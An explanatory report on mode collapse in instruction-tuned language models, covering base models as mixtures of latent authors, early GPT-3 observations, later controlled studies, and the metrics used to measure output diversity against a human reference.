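# Mode collapse in instruction-tuned language models and the simulation of varied human writers

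## What is mode collapse, and how can one model write like many people?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Mode collapse is a loss of variety in what the model writes. It gives nearly the same answer each time it gets the same request, although the people it is meant to represent would have given many different ones. Users see it mostly in chat assistants such as ChatGPT, which developers have trained to follow instructions and to please the people who rate their answers. Before that training, the models' answers tend to vary more. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites earlier findings of this difference in summarization, reasoning and open-ended writing.

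The narrowing may hardly matter to someone who wants one good answer, but it is a problem for researchers who use language models as stand-ins for people, for example to fill in surveys or to play the user when testing another AI system. They need the range of answers people give, including the odd and unhelpful ones. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue that most of these researchers ask an assistant to play a part, when a model without the extra training would imitate people better. They base this argument on a view of the language model as a mixture of many writers, which depends on how developers train these models.

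### From next-token prediction to a chat assistant

The model itself only takes in a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, formally defines a language model as a conditional distribution $p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$ over the next token given the tokens so far. To generate a text, software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats with the longer text. This process, called sampling, is why one prompt can lead to different texts on different runs.

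A user can sharpen or flatten the probabilities before each word is picked by setting the temperature. At temperature $T$, the software raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose three candidate words have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5 they become roughly 78, 20 and 2 per cent, and at 2 roughly 47, 33 and 19 per cent. At temperatures close to zero, the software picks the most probable word every time.

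Developers first train a model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it written by people. This stage is called pretraining, and a model that has had no other training is a base model. All later training is called post-training, and it produces an instruction-tuned model, or tuned model for short.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers continue next-token training on a collection of prompts with example answers, which makes those answers more probable. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, note that if each prompt has a single target answer, a model free to fit the data perfectly would give that answer with probability one.

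Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those judgements and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but fits the language model to the judgements without a reward model.

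Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the judges with a test. The model produces attempts at a maths problem or a piece of code, a program checks the results, and training makes the kind of attempt that passed more probable. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the objective itself as a cause of narrowing, because maximizing expected reward tends to concentrate probability on few outcomes even when several are valid.

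### A base model as a mixture of writers

In a simplified example, only four kinds of writer respond to the prompt "Write a story" in the training text. Fantasy hobbyists write 40 per cent of the stories, schoolchildren doing homework 30 per cent, crime writers 20 per cent and memoirists writing about their families 10 per cent. A base model that had learned this text perfectly would reproduce these shares. Over a thousand runs, it would write about 400 fantasy stories in the style of the hobbyists and about 100 memoirs in the style of the memoirists.

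In general form, with $z$ standing for the writer:

$$p(\text{text} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_z p(\text{text} \mid \text{context}, z)\; p(z \mid \text{context})$$

The left side is the probability the model assigns to a continuation, given the text so far. On the right, $p(z \mid \text{context})$ is the probability that $z$ is the writer, given the same text, and $p(\text{text} \mid \text{context}, z)$ is the probability of the continuation if $z$ is the writer. The sum runs over all the writers and weights each one's prediction by how likely they are to be the writer.

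Suppose half of the hobbyists' stories open with a dragon, as do a fifth of the schoolchildren's and none of the others. The chance of a dragon at the start is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 26 per cent. Once the dragon is part of the context, the writer is a hobbyist with probability 0.20/0.26, about 77 per cent, and a schoolchild with probability 23 per cent. The crime writers and memoirists are ruled out. So the model doesn't have to choose a writer before it starts. As Andreas describes it, information about the speaker enters the text gradually, with each random pick, and later tokens have to fit what is already there. A user can cause the same shift deliberately by putting the dragon in the prompt.

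Kang and colleagues write the formula with an integral instead of a sum, because people differ by degrees, and they include a speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals in $z$. Springer, Advani and colleagues use the same decomposition in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), with $z$ as the topic or intent of a text. The analyst can choose what $z$ stands for, since the equation follows from the ordinary rules of probability for any choice. It would hold even for a model with no internal representation of authors, so whether real networks contain something like $z$ has to be tested by experiment.

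Pretraining leads a model to the right shares, rather than to always writing fantasy, the most common kind, because of how the loss is calculated. The loss, called cross-entropy, is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens in human-written text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token. It is high when the model gives a low probability to text that people really wrote. If each kind of writer is recognizable from the first word, we can count only the loss on that choice of writer. A model with the true shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent then has an average loss of 1.85 bits per story. A model that gives fantasy 97 per cent and the other three kinds 1 per cent each has an average loss of 4.0 bits. If a model gave memoirists zero probability, the first memoir in the data would make its loss infinite.

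An even split of 25 per cent each gives a cross-entropy of 2.0 bits, which is also worse than 1.85. Cross-entropy therefore penalizes too much variety as well as too little, and is lowest when the model's proportions match the human ones exactly. In Kang and colleagues' notation, minimizing cross-entropy is equivalent to minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\text{human} \,\|\, \text{model})$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model's distribution accounts for the human one.

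Kang and colleagues state that this is an idealized limit, which requires enough training and a representative corpus. I think the representative corpus is the harder requirement to meet for anyone who wants to simulate a population.

The shares in the formula are shares of text, so a hobbyist who posts a chapter every night counts far more than a grandmother who wrote down one memory, and people who write nothing are not counted.

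Covering everybody also has a drawback when a model is too small for its data. Ian Goodfellow's tutorial on image generators, *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), illustrates this with data that form two separate humps and a model that can only produce a single bell curve. Minimizing the divergence in the direction described above stretches the curve over both humps, so much of its probability falls in the gap between them, where there are no data. Minimizing it in the opposite direction puts the curve on one hump and ignores the other. In writing, the gap would correspond to prose halfway between a schoolchild's and a crime writer's, which neither would produce.

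### The author whom a text implies

Literary theorists call such an inferred writer the implied author. Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, takes the term from Seymour Chatman's *Story and Discourse* (1978), which distinguishes the implied author from the real author of a narrative. Readers never meet the real author, so they infer one from the vocabulary, devices and attitudes on the page. This implied author may differ from both the living person and the story's narrator. A model in pretraining is in a similar position, because it sees a great many texts but has no direct evidence about the people who wrote them. This report uses "latent author" to mean the unstated writer, with a background, style, beliefs and aims, whom a text implies and whom a model can infer in order to continue the text.

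Andreas ran a small test of whether next-token training leads to such inferences. He imagined an encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. Type A believes one set of propositions, type B believes another, and type O believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author and doesn't state that author's type. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them. Of the articles he sampled from the network, 31 per cent fitted a type A author, 33 per cent fitted type B, and 36 per cent fitted only type O, so the network roughly preserved the equal proportions of the three types.

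The network also encoded the author's type, which a simple linear classifier recovered from the internal state at the fifth token with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for type A articles, the network produced type A propositions 89 per cent of the time. This is better evidence for a latent author than the output shares alone, because changing the internal state changed the text.

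Lists of propositions are very unlike prose, so Andreas turns to published experiments for more natural cases. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found one unit in it whose value tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. The unit predicted whether film reviews were favourable with 92 per cent accuracy, and fixing its value high or low made the network generate favourable or hostile reviews. Lin and colleagues asked language models questions whose most common answer on the internet is false. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38 to 58 per cent, though it contained no relevant facts. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered the share to below 20 per cent. Andreas calls such results narrow slices of what an author is. Sentiment and truthfulness are coarse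 traits, and none of these experiments shows that a model can keep writing as one particular person over many pages.

The pseudonymous writer janus reached a similar view after long use of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, and described it in the essay *Simulators* (2022). The essay calls the model a simulator, comparable to the laws of physics, and calls the characters and authors in its output simulacra, comparable to the things that move under those laws. A belief or goal in a sampled text belongs to the simulacrum rather than to the model. A different prompt may produce a simulacrum with the opposite goal without making the model any less accurate. The essay's view requires only the sampling loop, in which the text so far is the state and the model supplies the rule for the next step. It does not require a replica of the world inside the network, though the word "simulator" can misleadingly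 suggest one.

janus adds that a page or two of text leaves most of the process behind it undetermined. Kang and colleagues draw a practical consequence for simulated people. A few demographic traits in a prompt describe a crowd, so two runs from the same description may well produce people who contradict each other, and this is no error on the model's part. An experimenter who wants the same person twice has to supply a longer history, or add each new trait to the context as it appears.

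### What counts as mode collapse

The term "mode collapse" comes from image generation. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), by Goodfellow and colleagues, introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator rates how likely each image is to be real. The paper described a failure called "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator turns too many different random inputs into the same output. The later name refers to the modes, or peaks, of a distribution. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that the data have several modes, but the generator's samples come from only a few of them.

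Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* reports that complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common. In a partial collapse, for example, a batch of pictures may all show the same dog from different sides. The tutorial suggests that collapse happens because the generator does best against a fixed discriminator by mapping every input to the one image that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. Goodfellow regarded collapse as a defect of the training procedure, since a GAN is supposed to reproduce all of its data.

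Hamilton extended the term to language models in a study of stories from three OpenAI models. The essayist Gwern, in *Generative AI mode collapse*, treats the loss of variety after RLHF as analogous to the older problem. The analogy is imperfect because preference tuning does not train a model to reproduce the spread of human writing. A tuned model that always writes the same well-liked story may be doing what its training rewarded. Kang and colleagues count predictability and a consistent voice among the aims of post-training.

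A model shows mode collapse when its outputs for a given prompt repeat or resemble one another more than those of the population it is meant to represent. The human reference is the sample of human text or answers that stands for this population. A model that always answers "four" when asked for two plus two has not collapsed, because people give the same answer. The opposite error is over-dispersion, in which the model's outputs vary more than the population's. An even split among the four kinds of story writer would be a mild case.

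Low temperature can look like mode collapse from outside, but it leaves the model's own probabilities untouched. The four writers show the difference, if each is again recognizable from the first word so that temperature acts directly on the shares:

| Kind of writer | Base model | Base model at temperature 0.5 | Collapsed model | Collapsed model at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy hobbyist | 40% | 53% | 97% | 77% |
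| Schoolchild | 30% | 30% | 1% | 8% |
| Crime writer | 20% | 13% | 1% | 8% |
| Memoirist | 10% | 3% | 1% | 8% |

If the base model's temperature has been lowered to 0.5, setting it back to 1 recovers the original shares. Raising the collapsed model's temperature restores some variety, but it can't recover the three-to-one ratio of schoolchildren to memoirists. In a real model, the higher temperature would also affect every later word, making misspellings and nonsense more likely. Gwern goes further and calls the temperature setting useless after such tuning, arguing that the distribution is the same at all temperatures. This can be literally true only if one token has all the probability or all the candidates are equally likely.

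Despite the similar name, "model collapse" is a different problem from mode collapse. It occurs when developers train new models on the output of older ones, and the rarer kinds of text disappear over repeated rounds. The two problems can occur together. Gwern suggests that so much ChatGPT text now circulates online, and in the data of competing developers, that models without any RLHF come to imitate its sameness. If so, a recent base model may be a less clean sample of human writing than an old one. Springer and colleagues also mention in passing that variety among human writers can itself shrink when they use AI to write.

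### Fewer authors, or authors who do not respond

Dierking and colleagues name two separate ways a collapsed model can fail. Default collapse is a lack of variety when the prompt doesn't specify an author. "Write a story" should produce stories from all four kinds of writer, but the model in the table writes almost nothing except fantasy. In steerability loss, the prompt does specify an author, such as a retired crime writer, but the text hardly changes.

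A model can have either ability without the other. It might write fantasy 97% of the time by default but still produce a convincing crime story on request, in which case a researcher could restore the right mix by naming writers in the right proportions. Or it might keep the 40, 30, 20 and 10 split on the open prompt but return the same mix when the prompt asks for a crime writer, so naming writers would have no effect.

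In the formula, default collapse is a narrow $p(z \mid \text{context})$ when the context gives little information about the author. Steerability loss may occur because the probabilities of the writers don't change when the context specifies one of them. Kang and colleagues believe instruction tuning has this effect, making the personality in $z$ largely independent of the context. It may also occur when those probabilities change correctly but $p(\text{text} \mid \text{context}, z)$ has changed too, so that the model selects the crime writer but writes in the assistant's voice.

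Default collapse may be harmless or even desirable in an assistant. Dierking and colleagues accept a narrow default as a useful fallback if the user can override it, and worry only about models that can no longer depart from it. When they trained models towards one side of a disagreement over cultural values, the defaults narrowed and the ability to depart from them declined together, whether the training used SFT, RLHF or DPO. Those experiments measured which position a model took in multiple-choice questions and short free answers, so they do not show whether a model also loses the ability to write in different voices.

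## What did the first observations of mode collapse show?

In 2022, OpenAI sold access to several versions of GPT-3 and let users see the probabilities each one assigned to the next token. Users could give the same prompt to the base model, davinci, and to text-davinci-002, which was tuned to follow instructions. janus compared the two at length while working at the AI safety company Conjecture. Scott Alexander described some of the findings that September in Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, and janus's *Mysteries of mode collapse* gave a fuller account in November. A later review of janus's post credits it mainly with popularizing the term "mode collapse" for language models, and treats the rest as a case study whose exact details matter less.

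### Random numbers

janus's clearest test was to ask for a random number. The prompt contained a request for a random integer between 0 and 100 and the start of a reply, "Ok, the integer is", so that the next token would be the number itself. An even spread would give each of the 101 numbers just under 1 per cent. davinci came fairly close to this, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 gave 97 far more probability than any other number. Slight rewording usually left its top number unchanged. Entirely different prompts often produced a different one, mostly 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of anywhere from about 10 to 70 per cent. In the example from Astral Codex Ten, the top number was 63, at 36 per cent.

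People are also bad at choosing random numbers, so a model that favours some numbers might be imitating them accurately. To test this, janus tried prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die. text-davinci-002 gave the most probability to the highest number on the die, and a reader who reran a six-sided version found that the model gave six a probability of more than 73 per cent. Imitation of how people guess can't explain this result, because the speaker was only reading a number off a die.

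When the prompt looked like a Python session with a call to the random number function, text-davinci-002 did spread its probability fairly evenly, and more evenly than davinci. The spread was much less even when the same code appeared inside a chat. So tuning had not removed the model's ability to produce an even spread, at least for numbers, but the question-and-answer format suppressed it.

### Different beginnings, the same ending

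janus also asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?" and got nearly the same reply on each run: there is no one answer, and it is up to the individual to decide. Many tokens in these replies had a probability above 99 per cent. davinci's replies varied far more.

Next, janus changed the reply partway through and let the model continue, with the software always picking the most probable token. After janus changed one word, the text soon returned to almost the same ending. janus then inserted a remark that people believe in bugs because they mistake shadows for substance, and the final sentence was still identical to the original. A reply concluded that bugs are probably real only after further edits. janus called such endings attractors, a term from dynamical systems theory for states that a system returns to after a disturbance. janus had found none in the base model, even at low temperature.

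Raising the temperature did not stop the model from producing this ending. The replies hardly changed at 1.4. At 1.9 they soon became nonsense, but until then they still followed the "no one answer" pattern. janus concluded that tuning had done more than sharpen the base model's probabilities.

The post made the effect look more uniform than it was. A commenter who measured the openings of the reply found 38 per cent for "Yes", about 36 per cent for a version of "There is no simple answer" and 12 per cent for "Bugs are real". The range was still narrow, since these three openings accounted for 86 per cent of the probability. A second reader, who had estimated from the post that the evasive answer had a probability of about 90 per cent, got the same result as the commenter. A user could also easily steer the model away from the evasive answer, as adding a request to answer clearly and concisely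 raised the share of straightforward replies above 95 per cent.

janus attached more weight to an odder case. The prompt began a "greentext", a story in short lines in the style of the message board 4chan, about a lawyer whom Google's chatbot LaMDA hires through the engineer Blake Lemoine. In run after run, the narrator walked out almost as soon as the story had started. OpenAI's training examples are unlikely to have included stories of this kind, so janus inferred that the narrowing had spread well beyond the prompts used in tuning. But when another Conjecture researcher gave davinci part of the same story the following March, the narrator left in six of ten runs. That test used a low temperature of 0.3, which favours common endings. Even so, it shows that this ending was already a likely one for a base model, which weakens the greentext as evidence about tuning.

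Other prompts did not cause mode collapse in text-davinci-002. janus found collapse most often with questions and instructions, and when the preceding text contained something to repeat. Examples in the prompt could prevent it. When asked what the letters of the alphabet look like, the model described nearly all of them as arrangements of rectangles and lines. After janus added sample descriptions that each took a different approach, the model described the letters fairly accurately.

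### The wedding parties

The best-known story in the post is about a different model. Paul Christiano told janus that, while he was at OpenAI, the team trained a GPT model with a reward for positive sentiment, as scored by another model, and accidentally trained it too far. The model's text then ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. The plot usually led there in a sensible way, but in at least one case the model cut the story off with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding.

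text-davinci-002 had different attractors for different prompts, whereas here a single one covered every prompt the team tried. janus suggested that separate attractors might merge into one as training against a reward continues. The only support for this is an anecdote at second hand. Christiano's team had tested only prompts from a collection of fiction, and as far as he knew OpenAI did not investigate further.

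OpenAI did publish a similar case, in an appendix to its work on learning to summarize from human feedback. The researchers deliberately trained a model too far against a reward model fitted to human judgements of summaries. Its summaries of different posts all followed one template, with the same misspellings, such as "postponees" and "thoghtwise". Both cases show that excessive training against a reward can produce extreme collapse, but they are poor evidence about ordinary assistants, which developers try not to train that far.

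### The correction

The original title of janus's post ended with "due to RLHF". Later that November, janus learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. Many people had made the same mistake because OpenAI's InstructGPT paper described RLHF, and the company also used the InstructGPT name for models it had trained differently. As Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on highly scored answers from other models. OpenAI did use RLHF on its successor, text-davinci-003.

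| Model | Training |
|---|---|
| davinci | Next-token prediction only |
| code-davinci-002 | Next-token prediction only; the base for the two text-davinci models |
| davinci-instruct-beta | Instruction tuning without RLHF |
| text-davinci-002 | Supervised fine-tuning, including on highly rated model answers |
| text-davinci-003 | RLHF |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | RLHF and further tuning for conversation |

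The observations still stand after the correction, but they now show that a model can collapse without being trained with RLHF itself. RLHF may still have contributed indirectly. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the highly rated answers came from a mix of earlier trained models, with very few from base models, if any. If RLHF had already made some of those models' answers less varied, fine-tuning on them would have made the new model's answers less varied too. Outsiders could not check this because they did not know which models had written the answers.

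janus's comparison had a second weakness, since davinci is not the model from which OpenAI made text-davinci-002. This turned out to matter little for the random numbers. code-davinci-002, the real base model, gave predictions very similar to davinci's.

### Did RLHF make any difference?

In March 2023, the researcher who had rerun the greentext compared code-davinci-002 with both of its tuned descendants. The comparison used entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

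$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$. If all 101 numbers are equally likely, the entropy is 6.7 bits. If one number has a probability of 70 per cent and the others share the rest equally, the entropy is 2.9 bits.

On janus's original prompt, text-davinci-003 did not collapse onto 97. On another wording, the base model had the lowest entropy of the three models, but the researcher called this result weaker than hoped because text-davinci-002 apparently wasn't answering with a number in the right range. Across four prompts, two of them from janus's post, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy. The follow-up concluded that RLHF did not cause more collapse than supervised fine-tuning, and perhaps caused less, because RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the base model.

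The test used only four prompts, and the two new ones imitated a Python session and a command line. janus had already reported that text-davinci-002 gives fairly even numbers in a Python session, so half of the test used formats where little collapse was likely. The result shows that the preference for 97 was peculiar to one model, but it can't establish that RLHF preserves variety.

Two years later, West and Potts (2025) ran a better-controlled test in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. They compared one open base model, Llama-3.1, with four tuned versions of it, each in a smaller and a larger size. They asked every model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. All the tuned versions gave 7 too often, and their answers were at least roughly ten times as far from an even spread as the base model's. Changing the temperature did not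 remove the problem. Among the tuned versions, the one with only supervised fine-tuning came closest to an even spread. OpenAI's models had shown the opposite order, with text-davinci-002 more lopsided than its RLHF successor.

West and Potts confirm janus's main finding about numbers, using a base model that the tuned models were actually trained from. Their results differ from janus's on a smaller point. In janus's comparison, text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers seemed unrelated to either base model's, but the Llama-3.1 base model already answered 7 most often, and tuning made that answer even more common.

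When the models produced ten numbers in a row, the tuned versions spread them more evenly, but mostly by avoiding repeats. A truly random sequence of ten usually contains some repeats, as the base model's did. Evenly spread answers can therefore come from a process that is far from random.

### Calibration and rhyming poems

Gwern was unconvinced by the follow-up and replied that next-token entropy can miss sameness that readers notice. In the wedding stories, each sentence might have many likely continuations, so the entropy at each step could be ordinary even though every story ended in the same place. He suggested comparing whole texts by their meaning. The researcher had already tried this with a numerical text representation from OpenAI but gave up when it placed similar texts far apart.

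The reply also cited new evidence from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a calibrated model assigns 70 per cent confidence to each of a hundred answers, about seventy of them are right. GPT-4's base version was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and post-training made its calibration worse. The researcher added a note to the follow-up accepting this as a case in which RLHF lowers entropy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the GPT-4 result when stating that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves.

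This evidence is indirect for simulated writers, because multiple-choice questions have one right answer and a model can assign too much probability to its answers while still writing in many voices. The result matters more for simulated surveys, where an experimenter may want to treat the model's probabilities as the shares of people who would choose each option.

Gwern's own evidence came from poetry. ChatGPT seemed remarkably good at rhyme when it launched, but after reading many of its poems he saw the same four-line stanzas, regular rhythm, end rhymes and vaguely cheerful tone everywhere. The model kept rhyming even when he told it not to. He suspected that the people rating answers favoured rhyming verse because it is easy to judge. When he tried Japanese waka, a short unrhymed form, he got nothing usable from text-davinci-003, while text-davinci-002 easily varied its topics and forms.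 This ranking is the opposite of the one for random numbers, so a single test isn't enough to determine which of two models has collapsed more.

These were one reader's impressions, but Sawicki and colleagues found much the same in 2023 when they asked OpenAI's models for poems in the style of Walt Whitman, who rarely rhymed. Even with seventeen of his poems in the prompt, only about a quarter of the results departed from regular rhyming stanzas. Other researchers collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT and found that more than 90 per cent were repeats of the same 25 jokes. But one participant in the discussion reported little or no this kind of sameness in the poetry and prose of Claude, Anthropic's assistant.

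Neither the Whitman test nor the jokes included a base model. West and Potts included one in a small poetry contest, with four topics and five poems per topic from the larger Llama-3.1 base model and from each of two tuned versions. Human judges chose a base-model poem as the most original on all four topics, as their overall favorite on one, and as the most pleasant on none. Because only the top poem on each topic counts, the contest measures how unusual a model's writing can be rather than how much its poems differ from each other.

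### Hamilton's 4,374 stories

None of these tests systematically varied the author requested in the prompt. Hamilton did, using prompts built from six attributes with three options each. Four attributes described the author (education, sexual orientation, ethnicity and gender), with "unspecified" as one option for each. The other two set the reader (one person, a group or unspecified) and the type of text (story, political allegory or folktale). Hamilton ran all $3^6 = 729$ combinations in two wordings, "you are" and "write in the style of", on three models, davinci-instruct-beta, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. This produced $729 \times 2 \times 3 = 4{,}374$ stories, all generated at a temperature of 1 with a limit of about 300 words.

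Hamilton then used BERTopic, a program that groups texts with similar vocabulary and labels each group with its typical words. Most stories from the two older models didn't fit into any coherent group, and the groups that did appear were based on common words such as "said" and "just". gpt-3.5-turbo's stories formed many more groups, with labels as specific as "kofi, tree, village, man". The names Amara, Rachel and Mary recurred in its stories, whatever author the prompt described. Hamilton concluded that the model could no longer "generalize over authorship", meaning that it failed to adapt its writing to the requested author.

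The recurring names are good evidence of repetition, but weaker evidence that the stories imply a narrow range of authors. Topic groups reflect what a story is about, and one author can write about many things. In one of Hamilton's samples, text-davinci-003 was asked for a folktale by a white American and wrote about a girl named Mei in a Chinese village. A white American could have written that story, so its subject alone doesn't show whether the model took the requested author into account. Coherence also affects the grouping. davinci-instruct-beta's sample stories wander between subjects, which makes them hard to group by topic but doesn't mean they imply a wider range of authors.

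Each model wrote only one story for each exact prompt, so Hamilton could not compare the variation between simulated authors with the variation between repeated runs for the same author. A cruder test was possible, because each option of each attribute applied to 486 stories per model. That was enough to check whether, for example, the stories a model wrote as Black Americans differed systematically from those it wrote as white Americans. Hamilton does not report such a check and relies on reading the stories by hand. He also describes gpt-3.5-turbo inconsistently, placing it "on the threshold" of failing in the discussion but saying in the conclusion that it fails.

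Hamilton also believed that no one had reported mode collapse in language models before. That may have been true of academic journals, but janus had described it under the same name more than a year earlier. None of the three models tested was a base model, which is a more serious gap for anyone choosing a model. Hamilton warns social scientists that gpt-3.5-turbo may represent a given group of people less accurately than GPT-2 or the original GPT-3, but the experiment tested neither of those and had no human stories to measure accuracy against.

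## How is variety in model output measured?

### The chance that two answers match

A simple way to measure variety is to draw two answers to the same prompt at random and check whether they match. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, call the chance of a match the collision probability. If $p_i$ is the share of answers of kind $i$, both draws land on that kind with probability $p_i^2$, so

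$$C = \sum_i p_i^2$$

The four kinds of story writer, with human shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, have a collision probability of 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.30. A tuned model that wrote the same kinds of story in shares of 64, 27, 8 and 1 per cent would have a collision probability of 0.489. The collision ratio is the model's figure divided by the human one, or 1.63 in this example. A ratio above 1 means mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means over-dispersion.

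The inverse, $1/C$, is the effective number of choices. It is 3.3 for the human writers and 2.0 for the model. The model still writes all four kinds of story, but two of its stories picked at random are the same kind as often as if it chose evenly between only two kinds.

A base model that had learned the human shares would produce exactly this narrower mix if sampled at a temperature of one third, so the ratio depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

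Whole stories almost never match word for word, so for long texts Skobelev and colleagues replace the match with a similarity score between 0 and 1 and average it over pairs. The ratio then depends heavily on which score is used. Suppose two stories by the same kind of writer have a similarity of 1, and two by different kinds have a similarity of 0.7 because all the stories are short and in English. The average is 0.79 for the human mix and 0.85 for the model, and the ratio falls from 1.63 to 1.07 although the shares of each kind of writer haven't changed. Ratios based on different similarity scores therefore can't be compared.

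### Measures of wording

Token entropy applies the entropy formula from the random-number tests to the model's probabilities for each next token and averages the results. It is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one token at each step. The average combines all sources of uncertainty, and in a long text most of that uncertainty is about phrasing. A 300-token story with 2 bits of entropy per token has 600 bits in total. The choice among the four kinds of writer accounts for 1.85 of those bits in the human mix and 1.28 in the tuned model's. If nothing else changed, this drop would lower the average by about 0.002 bits per token, which is too little to notice. This is the arithmetic behind Gwern's objection about the wedding stories.

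Other measures need only the texts. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and the distinct n-gram score is the number of different n-grams in the outputs divided by the total number. "The sea was calm" and "the sea was rough" contain six two-word runs, of which four are different, so they score 0.67. "The sea was calm" and "the water lay still" share no two-word run, so they score 1, even though they mean nearly the same thing and the first two sentences have opposite meanings.

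Longer texts also score lower, because new word combinations become rarer as a text grows. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* corrects for this by dividing the number of distinct n-grams by the number expected from a uniform random draw, then averaging the results for n-grams of one to five words.

Self-BLEU is based on BLEU, which scores a machine translation by counting the n-grams it shares with a human translation. Self-BLEU instead compares each output with the model's other outputs and averages the scores, so a high value means little variety. It would also rate the two sea sentences with opposite meanings as more alike than the paraphrases. Repetition within a single text lowers the distinct n-gram score, but Self-BLEU only compares each text with the others.

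### Measures of meaning

Researchers compare meanings with an embedding model, a network that turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They usually compare the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Mean embedding distance is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of texts. If the four kinds of writer write unrelated texts and each kind always writes the same text, this distance equals $1 - C$, or 0.70 for the human writers and 0.51 for the tuned model.

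Mean similarity does not show how a set of outputs is distributed. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that one dominant answer with a few very different ones can have the same mean similarity as a set of mild rephrasings. The difference matters for simulating a population, because only the first set contains minority answers.

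The Vendi score estimates how many different texts a sample effectively contains. The calculation starts with a table of the similarities between all $n$ outputs, divided by $n$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of this table add up to one and indicate roughly how much of the sample belongs to each independent group. The score is

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

The Vendi score is 1 if all $n$ outputs are identical and $n$ if they have nothing in common. In the simplified example, the eigenvalues are the writers' shares, and the Vendi scores are about 3.6 for the human writers and 2.4 for the tuned model. Both are higher than the effective numbers from the collision probability, because squaring gives rare kinds less weight. The score can't exceed the number of outputs, so only samples of the same size should be compared.

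The quality of the embeddings limits both measures. In 2021 Tevet and Berant tested automatic measures of variety against human judgements. Schaeffer and colleagues report that an embedding measure did best on variety in content but still did worse than human raters. Its performance also fell once the texts no longer differed in form, which suggests that it partly responds to wording.

A contradiction score uses a classifier trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The score works well for opinions because it can distinguish answers such as "the tax is fair" and "the tax is unfair", which share a topic and almost all their words. It is less informative for fiction, since two stories about different people need not contradict each other. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* notes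 that, even for opinions, contradictory answers may reflect either a range of views or incoherence.

These measures can give conflicting results for the same texts. The study sampled 16 stories per prompt from versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish it at each stage of training. Post-training made the stories much more varied by the lexical score, which rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Olmo 3 Think, a version trained to reason before it answers. The stories became much less varied by the semantic score, which fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and by the Vendi score, which fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The Think stories were still logically distinct by the contradiction score, which was 1.12; a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh agreements.

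I trust the fall in variety of meaning more than the rise in variety of wording. The study sampled at a temperature of 0.6, while the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. Base models often repeat phrases at low temperatures, so some of the rise may be due to repetition in the base model's output. The Vendi score doesn't independently confirm the fall in variety of meaning, because it uses the same embeddings.

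### Why variety needs a human reference

A simulation needs as much variety as the people it simulates and no more, so raw diversity is the wrong target. A program that picked every word at random from a dictionary would score close to the maximum on distinct n-grams and token entropy, but it would be useless as a simulated person. The table shows how several measures rate four sets of shares, still assuming that the writers have nothing in common.

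| | Human writers | Tuned model | Even split | Reversed shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares (%) | 40/30/20/10 | 64/27/8/1 | 25/25/25/25 | 10/20/30/40 |
| Entropy of the choice of writer (bits) | 1.85 | 1.28 | 2.00 | 1.85 |
| Mean distance | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Vendi score | 3.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Collision probability | 0.30 | 0.489 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
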